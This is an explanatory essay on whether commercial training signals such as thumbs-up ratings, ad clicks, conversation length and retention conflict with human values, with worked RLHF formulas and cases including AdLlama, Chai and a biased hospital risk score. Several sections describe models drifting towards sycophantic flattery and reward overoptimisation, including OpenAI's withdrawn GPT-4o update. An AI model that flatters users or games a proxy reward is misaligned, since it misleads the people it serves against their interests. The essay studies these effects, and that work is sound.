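# Whether commercial reward objectives in training conflict with human values in deployed models

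## The question and the terms it needs

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time and whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting the parameters until the model writes the way the developer wants. Developers need something to measure during training, and several of the available measurements also predict revenue, such as whether people click, keep talking, press a thumbs-up button or come back the following week. A commercial signal is a measurement that a company uses, in training or in choosing between models, because it predicts revenue. The worry is that models that score well on commercial signals serve their users worse than they could, and sometimes also harm other people.

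A woman who pays a monthly subscription for a chatbot might tell it that she plans to leave her salaried job next month and put her savings into a bakery, and ask for advice. The chatbot could reply warmly, congratulating her on her courage and offering to help pick a name. Or it could reply cautiously, pointing out that her savings would cover the rent for about five months, asking whether her husband has agreed to the loan, and suggesting that she try a weekend market stall first. Which reply she gets depends largely on how the company trained the model.

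### From predicting text to giving advice

A loss function is a formula that turns a model's output into a number, where lower is better. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of text taken mostly from the web. The loss is high when the model gave the true next fragment a low probability. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

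A pretrained model contains a great deal of information but makes a poor adviser. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has built several open models, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then disconnected fragments about the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Such a model might answer the bakery message with a forum post from another would-be baker.

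The standard fix dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors write good answers by hand and the model trains on them with the same next-fragment loss as before, which makes similar answers more probable. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

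Then comes the reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. To train it, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. For each pair of replies the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply))

where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so that the result reads as a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the warm bakery reply 2 points and the cautious one 1 point. The difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a contractor prefers the warm reply. If the contractor did prefer it, the loss is small (0.31). If she preferred the cautious reply, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Contractors are not a very consistent yardstick: any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons,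 and the reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Together with the human comparisons, this makes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. What the algorithm raises is slightly more than the raw score:

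reward = r(reply) − β · log(probability of the reply now / probability after fine-tuning)

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, and β sets its size. With β at 0.1, a reply that is ten times as probable as it was under the fine-tuned model loses 0.23 points. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which means pushing a measurable stand-in (a proxy) so far that the thing it stood for stops improving or gets worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model scores better on new prompts too, but the score measures only the proxy.

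From here on, "training objective" means either a loss that training lowers or a reward that it raises. RLHF supplies only part of a current model's objective. Lambert lists it beside supervised fine-tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that method, the reward comes from a program that checks whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests, rather than from anyone's approval.

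After training, a company usually has several candidate models and must decide which to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the routine for ChatGPT: automated tests of ability, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety evaluations, and then a small A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new model and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups most likely comes from the models. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

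An A/B test shapes the product without changing a model's parameters, because a model that loses the test may never be released. Over a dozen releases, a company could select for models that people use more, even if it kept every commercial measurement out of its loss and reward functions.

### Profit, retention, thumbs-up, behaviour

The common claim that a chatbot "is optimised for profit" conflates four things: what the company wants (profit), what its product team tracks (say, retention, the share of users still active after a stated period), what goes into training (say, a thumbs-up), and what the model does.

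Companies do not simply train on profit, because it arrives once a quarter and depends on wages, chip prices and competitors as much as on any one reply. Retention is more closely tied to the product, but when a user cancels a subscription, it is hard to tell which of two hundred conversations caused it. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and applies to a single reply. In *Position*, a conference paper on training language models for well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this a credit-assignment problem: the longer an outcome takes to arrive, the sparser and noisier the feedback, and the more training relies on whatever signal is plentiful.

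The further a measure is from profit, the less closely it may track profit. On a flat monthly fee, a subscriber who uses the model all night adds to the company's computing costs but pays nothing extra, so the most profitable customer may be one who renews every month and uses it little. Under usage-based pricing, the same heavy use brings in revenue. Anderson and colleagues treat usage-based pricing and retention targets as two forms of the same pressure towards continued interaction. That seems right for usage-based pricing but less certain for retention, since people also renew a service that solves their problem in five minutes.

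Thumbs-up ratings and retention can also favor different replies. The woman with the bakery might press thumbs-up on the warm reply and cancel in the spring, when rent has used up her savings, or she might be annoyed by the cautious reply and still subscribe three years later. A company may adopt thumbs-up ratings because they predict revenue on average, but in a particular case they can favor the reply that brings in less.

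The step from thumbs-up to behaviour is the least predictable, because training reinforces whatever features of a reply happened to accompany approval, such as correct arithmetic, a friendly tone, length, or agreement with the user. Researchers call agreement or flattery sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

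The model doesn't need to want profit, or anything else, for this process to work. The training algorithm makes some replies more probable, and the word "subscription" need not appear anywhere in the data. A model can flatter the bakery owner because flattering replies scored well. Whether trained models acquire goals of their own is an open research question, but the claim about commercial signals does not depend on the answer. Asking a chatbot whether it cares about its maker's revenue therefore doesn't test the claim, because a truthful "no" would be compatible with every form of commercial pressure described so far.

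Not every human rating is a commercial signal. The contractors who ranked replies for InstructGPT were following written instructions, not rating a product they paid for. Ouyang and colleagues say the model absorbed the preferences of some 40 contractors, the OpenAI researchers who wrote the instructions, and, through the choice of prompts, OpenAI's business customers. They add that such a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. So commercial interest can also enter through companies that build products on someone else's model.

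### What "human values" could mean here

"Human values" is just as hard to define. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things a machine could follow, including a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, their interests, and moral values. For commercial signals, four meanings matter most.

A momentary preference is what someone chooses or approves of at the time. A thumbs-up records little else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link even though doing so neither benefits her nor reflects her values.

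A person's considered preference is what she would choose if she had the relevant facts and time to think. The bakery owner may want praise tonight but be glad tomorrow that somebody showed her the rent figures. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things and a usable proxy for them, but the wrong final target.

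Welfare is how well a person's life goes. Anderson and colleagues define well-being as how much an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, beyond her mood at the time. They propose measuring it days or weeks after the interaction with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

Duties to third parties concern everyone else. The husband whose name is on the loan never used the chatbot, so no reward function includes his ratings. The same is true, on a larger scale, of people affected by the misinformation that spreads when platforms pursue engagement (how often, how long or how deeply people use a product).

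Considered preference and welfare usually coincide, and "the user's interest" here means both. But they can conflict. After studying the numbers, the woman may decide that she would rather try and fail than stay in her job. A reply that helps her do it serves her considered preference but may well leave her poorer. Both can also conflict with what she owes her husband.

Much of the disagreement about commercial training comes from people meaning different things by "human values." If the term means momentary preferences, a thumbs-up measures human values almost directly, and training on it conflicts with them little. Defenders of ordinary preference training hold roughly this view. They argue that a model that gives people what they ask for is useful and unobtrusive, while one that pursues their long-term good will seem preachy and impose somebody's contested idea of a good life. Because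 of this objection, Anderson and colleagues ask only for an opt-in mode in which the model gives reasons for any pushback and users can overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

Considered preference avoids much of the charge of paternalism because the user remains the judge, but it can't be measured directly from button clicks. Moral values are even harder to measure. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria that people apply for their own sake when making choices, rather than as a means to something else. No measure is generally accepted, so an experimental result about "values" is only as informative as the measure used. A questionnaire on regret, a rating by experts and a test of factual accuracy can give three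 different results for the same model.

### The claim in five premises

With the terms in place, the claim that commercial objectives conflict with human values comes apart into five premises.

1. Companies use commercial signals to train the models they deploy, or to select them.
2. These signals rank some outputs differently from human values.
3. Optimisation moves models towards those outputs.
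4. The effect survives the rest of training and the checks before release, and reaches users.
5. Giving human values more weight in the objective reduces the effect, at some commercial price.

The conflict is a range of behaviour in which raising the commercial signal lowers the chosen measure of human values. It occurs in real products only if premises 1 to 4 are all true. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%. In practice, each premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree, and all four may hold for one product but not another.

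They also need different kinds of evidence. Whether companies use commercial signals is a question about conduct that documents and disclosures can answer, but the record is incomplete. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, outsiders do not know the basic trade-offs of character training (shaping a model's personality), and that they need this knowledge to understand how companies change models to maximise engagement.

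Premise 2 covers only some requests. The rankings agree on many others, because the user can see at once whether the code runs or the summary is accurate. Anderson and colleagues regard immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and looking things up. They see the problem in personal advice, which includes the bakery question. So the issue is how many requests are like hers and how much is at stake in them.

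A signal can also rank replies badly without doing damage. If the drift penalty is strong, or training is short, the model may barely move towards the flattering reply. So testing premise 3 requires experiments in which researchers train a model on the signal and observe its behaviour. But an experiment with a thumbs-up as the only reward cannot establish premise 4, because commercial developers combine many rewards. In OpenAI's account, the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. A reward for accuracy may offset a reward for approval, and a tester may catch a problem that neither reward prevented.

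Premise 5 is about the remedy, and it could be false even if the conflict is real. Giving values more weight in training might achieve little, since any measure of values is itself a proxy that training can overoptimise. Or it might work without reducing profit. If subscribers dislike the cautious reply at first but keep subscribing for years, then the thumbs-up conflicts with the user's interest but profit does not, and the company has been training on the wrong signal.

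## How economic returns enter loss and reward functions

Companies use commercial signals to train and select models, and a few have published how. A developer can train a model to predict an amount of money or a click. It can use predicted user reactions to choose training examples. It can fit a reward model to users' behaviour and train a language model to maximise its score, much as InstructGPT's developers did with contractors' rankings. Or it can leave training unchanged, test finished models on users and release the one that does best on a business metric. The case outsiders have examined most closely comes from American hospitals and predates chatbots.

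### A label that measures money

In supervised learning, every training example comes with a label, the answer the model should learn to produce. In pretraining, the label is the next piece of text. A company that wants to predict something vaguer, such as which patients need the most care, has to pick a column in its data as the label, and the column with the cleanest records is often one that measures money.

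*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The program calculates a risk score from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors decided about those between the 55th and 97th.

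The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. A common loss for a task like this (the manufacturer's own may differ) is the squared error:

loss = (predicted spending − actual spending)²

Two hypothetical patients both have diabetes, high blood pressure and weak kidneys. One sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year. The other sees doctors less often because she can't easily get time off work, and costs $7,200. A model that predicts $8,100 for both has an error of $900 on each. If anything in the claims distinguishes the two, such as the number of specialist visits, training reduces the loss by moving the predictions towards $9,000 and $7,200. The second patient then drops down the list for extra care, though she is just as ill.

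Much the same thing happened to Black patients in the study, which compared 6,079 of them with 43,539 White patients. The score was fair as a forecast of spending. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors. When they simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

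The bias was in the label, so a more accurate forecast of spending would have been just as biased. This differs from overoptimisation, in which training pushes a good proxy too far.

Changing the label greatly increased the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, and looked at the patients with the highest 3% of scores. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The top group under the chronic-condition label accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% under the total-cost label, so a hospital that wanted only to find expensive patients would have done worse by switching.

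The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of that improvement was inevitable because the new label included health and the researchers measured the bias in illnesses. The figures also describe only whom the program would select and do not show that anyone became healthier.

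Leaving the final decision to doctors raised the share of Black patients only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing those with the worst predicted health instead would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Medical spending is an ambiguous example of a commercial signal. The patients had risk-based contracts, under which a health system typically gains or loses money depending on what their care costs, so a forecast of spending has financial value. But non-profit hospitals and government agencies use the same label, and Obermeyer and colleagues call it a reasonable choice because the programs exist partly to save money. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer adds that cost figures are available in many data sets and need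 no cleaning. A financial measure can end up in a loss function mainly because it is convenient, without anyone deciding to put money ahead of patients.

### Choosing the examples that users will probably like

A company can use rejection sampling to change a chatbot's training examples while keeping the ordinary next-token loss. It first records what users did after each reply, for instance whether they wrote back, and trains a small model to predict that reaction. The chatbot then writes several replies to each of many prompts, and the small model scores them. The company keeps the best reply to each prompt, usually only if its score passes a threshold, and trains the chatbot on these replies as if contractors had written them.

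Training a chatbot on its highest-scoring replies can change it quickly. Suppose a quarter of its replies end with a question, and the small model always scores those above the rest because questions tend to draw an answer. If the chatbot writes eight replies to each prompt, the chance that none of them ends with a question is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10%. So after one round, the share of new training examples that end with a question rises from 25% to about 90%. The formula for the loss function stays the same, so inspecting it would not reveal this change.

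Meta has used this method for its AI characters on Instagram and WhatsApp. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports that Meta selected training examples partly by predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

The effect is limited in any one round because the company can only pick from replies that the chatbot already writes. The small model's predictions are also unreliable. A user with a free evening will write back to almost anything, and the model may treat the reply as the cause.

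### Clicks as a reward: AdLlama

Reinforcement learning removes the first of those limits, because the model can drift towards text it would rarely have written before. The most detailed public example is from Meta's advertising business. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser enters text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can accept, edit or ignore them and run up to five versions of the ad.

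Meta released the first version of this tool in November 2023. It was a small Llama 2 model trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate ads that a larger model had rewritten under instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". A second version was also trained on rewrites by human contractors. AdLlama starts from the second version and adds reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the click-through rate, the number of clicks on an ad divided by the number of times people see it.

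Meta already had the data because many advertisers test several human-written texts while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. A difference in clicks should therefore come mostly from the text, though some may come from the audience, since Meta's delivery system influences who sees which version. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts with at least 2,000 views and formed about 7 million pairs, marking the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the preferred one.

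To turn the pairs into scores, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strength from pairwise contests. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two texts, then

P(text 1 gets the higher click-through rate) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

and the loss for the reward model is

loss = −log σ(r(text with more clicks per view) − r(text with fewer))

This is the InstructGPT loss again, with Facebook users in place of contractors.

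A hypothetical bookshop runs two texts under the same photograph. One reads "New novels every Friday, and the first coffee is on us." The other reads "Everyone is talking about this book. Get yours before it sells out." Ten thousand people see each text. The coffee text gets 290 clicks (2.9%) and the sell-out text gets 340 (3.4%), so the sell-out text becomes the preferred one.

Early in training, the reward model might score the coffee text at 0.5 and the sell-out text at 0.2. That gives the sell-out text a 43% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.85. Training then lowers the coffee score and raises the sell-out score. When they reach 0.3 and 0.6, the sell-out text has a 57% chance of winning and the loss is 0.55. These numbers would be the same whether or not the book was close to selling out.

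The finished reward model ordered about 57% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Noise in the click data keeps the achievable accuracy low. Over 2,000 views, a text with a true click-through rate of 3% will usually show a rate between about 2.3% and 3.7%. If the true rates of two texts differ by 0.2 percentage points, chance will often reverse their order. A weak signal can still be useful with 7 million pairs to learn from. Jiang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict the click-through rate itself, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

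The language model then trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a model in small, limited steps. It raises the average of

reward = r(text) − β · KL(current model, reference model) − α · length(text)

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of the log-probability ratio in InstructGPT's penalty, so it measures how far the model has drifted from where it started. Jiang and colleagues added the length term, which counts the fragments in the text, because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

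Meta has published neither weight, so this example assumes that β is 0.1 and α is 0.005, and that the coffee text has 16 fragments and the sell-out text 20. Before any drift, the coffee text has a reward of 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22 and the sell-out text has a reward of 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50. PPO therefore makes the sell-out text more probable, and its drift penalty grows as it does. The two rewards become equal once the odds of writing the sell-out text rather than the coffee text are about 16 times what they were. If β were 0.05, they would become equal at about 270 times. A gap of half a percentage point in clicks can therefore become a very large gap in what the model writes, and its size depends heavily on β, which outsiders don't know.

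Overoptimisation did occur. The reward model's score kept rising during training, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The team chose an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) using a small round of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data. The ratings brought human judgement back into the process at the end, at least for defects that a reader can spot in the text.

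From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta ran a test with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest the second imitation model, and the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a range for the true effect from just under 1% to about 13%. Without the statistical adjustments, the click-through rates were 3.04% and 3.44%.

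Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), but no more ads. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. Both groups' models had the same base and imitation training, so the gains come from the reinforcement learning on clicks.

The test measured clicks, views, ads and variations. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether AdLlama's ads were more or less truthful than the imitation model's, what happened to the people who clicked, or how many purchases followed. They describe click-through rate as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal.

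Truthfulness was a known risk with these tools because the machine-written examples for the imitation models contained more invented claims than the human-written ones. The team discusses limitations in creativity, in following the advertiser's instructions and in the variety of ads on the platform, but not in truthfulness. Advertisers must approve each text before it runs and would probably catch a false opening time. They have less reason to object to a misleading claim that could help sales, such as "before it sells out" when a bookseller has 500 copies in stock.

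AdLlama is therefore strong evidence that a company can get more clicks by turning clicks into a training reward. Readers supplied the feedback, but the product's customers were advertisers, and the results provide no evidence about whether readers were worse off.

### Conversation length as a reward: Chai

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its engineers turned conversation into a reward two years before Meta published AdLlama. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, considered contractors' rankings too slow and expensive, so they labelled replies automatically:

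label = 1 if the user sends at least K more messages after the reply, otherwise 0

Suppose a user sends ten messages, gets a reply to each and then leaves. With K at 2, the first eight replies get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Those two count as failures whether she left because they bored her, because she had to go to dinner, or because they answered her question. Few people use Chai to get a question answered, though.

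The team tried two other labels. The first was 1 unless the user pressed a button to have the reply rewritten, and the second was 1 if the user gave the reply enough stars. For each label, a reward model learned to predict the probability of a 1 from the reply and the conversation before it.

At each turn, Chai's chatbot wrote four replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score from the reward model. Chai did not use the score to change the chatbot's parameters. The commercial signal entered only the reward model's loss, but it influenced every reply users saw.

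Over 30 days, the company compared three reward models with a version of the app that had none:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three for user retention. The rewrite label, which records dissatisfaction with a particular reply, barely lengthened conversations but had about twice the effect on retention. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 percentage points, so the order of the first two rows is likely but not certain. Still, a company that depends on returning users for revenue would probably have earned less than it could have by training for length alone.

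A chatbot can keep users without satisfying them. Irvine and colleagues start by roughly equating the two, on the idea that people who find a chatbot captivating talk longer and come back, but they measured only use and ratings. Someone might return to a companion app every night for a month because it cheers her up or because she has stopped calling her friends, and both would raise retention equally.

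### Release decisions without a gradient

Gradient training requires a formula that links the model's parameters to the objective, so that the algorithm can work out which small changes would improve it. No such formula exists for next month's renewals, which depend on what thousands of people decide to do. A company can still select for renewals by running an A/B test between candidate models, which may differ in their data, reward weights or random starting point, and keeping the one with the best figures.

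Suppose four candidate models differ in their true effect on weekly use by about 1% (one standard deviation), and a test measures that effect with an equally large error. Releasing the model with the best test result raises weekly use by about 0.7% on average compared with picking one at random. Ten such releases would add about 7% if the gains accumulate. This selection can also change traits that nobody at the company chose to change. If slightly more flattering models win slightly more often, the product becomes more flattering over the ten releases.

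Chai selected reward models in two stages. It first measured conversation length over about 12 hours, then ran a 30-day retention test only on the models that beat the previous best. Nie and colleagues report that Meta tests updates to its social chatbots for seven days.

This kind of selection has a weak effect compared with training. Choosing one of four candidates gives the company very little information compared with the 7 million comparisons behind AdLlama's reward model, and managers can overrule the result. Selection can also protect users. If a reward favours replies that people soon tire of, a long enough test will show retention falling, though a one-week test may well miss it.

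### Revenue, noise and delay

The signals in these cases differ in how close they are to revenue, how noisy they are and how long a company must wait for them.

| Signal | Distance from revenue | Main source of noise | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on an ad | Stands in for a purchase from the advertiser | Chance, when few people have seen the text | Seconds |
| Stars or thumbs-up | Approval of one reply, loosely tied to renewal | Few replies get a rating, and most ratings are high | Seconds |
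| User writes back | More use, which may or may not bring in money | People leave for unrelated reasons | Minutes |
| Retention after 30 days | Close, for a subscription or an app with ads | One outcome for a whole month of replies | A month |
| Medical spending | Money itself, as an expense | Access to care varies as well as illness | Up to a year |

On Chai's platform, users gave the maximum of four stars in 84.3% of ratings, so a high rating did little to distinguish the best replies. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by about 1%, within its margin of error. One that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by nearly 10%, which suggests that low ratings were more informative.

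A year's delay matters less for medical spending than for a chatbot. Illness and prices change fairly slowly, so old insurance claims remain useful, and a company can train on years of them at once. Retention records describe how people responded to a particular chatbot, which its developer may have replaced by the time the records are complete.

Irvine and colleagues call retention the overall measure that companies often aim to optimise, but a "challenging and expensive" one. To measure 30-day retention, Chai had to keep at least 10,000 new users in each group on the same chatbot for the whole month. Reliably detecting a small improvement, such as a rise from 10% to 10.5% in the share of users who remain after a month, takes far more people, about 58,000 in each group.

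Using retention as a reward also runs into the credit-assignment problem. If one reply raises a user's chance of staying from 10% to 10.1%, an experiment needs about 1.4 million users in each group to detect the effect. A chatbot writes millions of different replies, and no company can run that experiment for each one.

Developers usually train on a signal that arrives sooner than retention data, then check later whether retention changed with it. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, still does this. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for what users do later in their visit, and the company uses a count of "successful sessions" to judge whether those rewards work. That count correlates with how many days people are active over two weeks (p < 0.01).

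The p-value shows only that the correlation is unlikely to be zero, not that producing more successful sessions would bring people back. Enthusiasts probably have more good sessions and more active days anyway, so it matters that Pinterest also tracks daily, weekly and monthly active users in its A/B tests. Chai's results are another reason for caution, because conversation length and retention both rose with every reward model, but the order of the models differed between the two measures.

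### What companies leave undisclosed

Outside researchers rarely get as much access as Obermeyer and colleagues, whose data included the program's inputs, its scores, its label and the patients' later health. Most researchers who study large commercial algorithms have to guess at the objective. Chai was unusually open and released its models and anonymised conversations. Meta published AdLlama's formulas without the weights, which largely determine how far the model moves towards the ads that get clicks. Nie and colleagues describe the development of social chatbots in general as "largely opaque".

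Companies publish less about general assistants. OpenAI disclosed the thumbs-up reward in its April 2025 update only after the update had gone wrong, and it gave no figure for the reward's weight. Companies do not routinely say whether they use time spent, return visits or renewals in their rewards or to choose training examples. They also do not publish how large a gain in use would justify releasing a model that did slightly worse on another measure, or how many candidate models they tested and rejected.

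The published cases are also a skewed sample, because companies tend to write up methods that worked, and ads and companion apps are designed for engagement. These cases establish the first premise for those products, as OpenAI's account does for one update of a general assistant. For other assistants, the premise is plausible but mostly undocumented.

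## When two objectives conflict

A commercial signal and a measure of human values can score many replies differently and still both improve through most of training. To define when they conflict, we can take as given a commercial score R for each reply, such as a predicted thumbs-up, and a score V on a chosen measure of human values. How well real ratings track users' interests is a separate, empirical question.

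Suppose a chatbot has three ways to answer the woman with the bakery plan. The scores are invented.

| Answer | R | V |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and honest: gives the rent figures and suggests a market stall | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Warm and honest: gives the same advice, with encouragement | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Flattering: praises her courage and offers to pick a name | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Switching from the plain answer to the warm one raises both scores, but switching from the warm answer to the flattering one raises R by 0.15 and lowers V by 0.65.

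### Local and global conflict

A chatbot doesn't give the same answer every time. It has a policy, a set of probabilities for the replies it might write, and training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters. The gradient of R is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how fast the average R rises as that parameter increases. If training takes a small step of size ε along this gradient, then

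change in V ≈ ε · (gradient of R · gradient of V)

The dot inside the brackets is the inner product, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When it is negative, R and V conflict locally, because the step that raises R lowers V.

In a model with only two parameters, if the gradient of R is (3, 1) and the gradient of V is (1, −1), the inner product is 3 − 1 = 2. A small step along the gradient of R then raises V, even though increasing the second parameter alone would lower it. If the gradient of V is instead (−1, 1), the inner product is −2 and the same step lowers V. Even then, increasing only the second parameter would raise both. A local conflict means that the steepest direction for increasing R lowers V, but there is usually another direction that raises R without lowering V. Every small increase in R has to lower V only if the two gradients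 point in exactly opposite directions.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a version of this test that needs only a sample of replies and their scores. When the drift penalty β is large, so that training moves the model only slightly,

change in V ≈ (1/β) · covariance of R and V

The covariance is positive if replies that score above average on R also tend to score above average on V. Suppose the chatbot gives the plain answer 80% of the time, the warm one 19.9% and the flattering one 0.1%. The covariance is about +0.0007, so light training on R raises V a little. If the chatbot instead gives the warm answer 94% of the time and the flattering one 6%, the covariance is −0.0055 and the same training lowers V. Each reply has the same scores in both cases, so whether the two objectives conflict locally depends on how often the model already gives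 each reply.

Shapira and colleagues applied the test to questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased agreement with the user on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and reduced it on the rest. Every question contained a planted mistake, so the 30–40% figure does not apply to ordinary conversations.

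R and V conflict globally when their best policies differ. The policy with the highest V always gives the warm honest answer, and the one with the highest R always flatters. A global conflict may do no damage if training stops well before it reaches the flattering policy. Two objectives with the same best policy can still conflict during training if some replies just short of the best score high on R and low on V.

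### Keeping the highest score

Chai's method of showing users the highest-scoring of four replies is called best-of-n sampling, here with n = 4. In the bakery example, the flattering answer has the highest R, so it wins whenever it appears among the candidates at all. If the chatbot writes it with probability p, then

probability that the user sees flattery = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.001 and the starting probabilities above, the results are:

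| Candidates (n) | Plain | Warm | Flattering | Average R | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 58.6% | 0.4% | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 2.8% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 256 | 0.0% | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.69 | 0.54 |

At first, extra candidates mostly replace plain answers with warm ones, and V rises until n reaches 13. By then few plain answers are left to replace, so further gains in R come mainly from flattery. A product team that tracked only R would see it improve in every row.

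A company can reach the result in the last row without drawing 1,000 candidates at once. If it chooses the best of ten, trains the chatbot to copy the winners perfectly, and does this three times, the result is the same as choosing the best of 1,000, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Real training copies less faithfully, so it would take more rounds.

### Overoptimisation and the drift penalty

The rise and fall of V in the table is overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models.

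The gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it closely followed the formula

gain in gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

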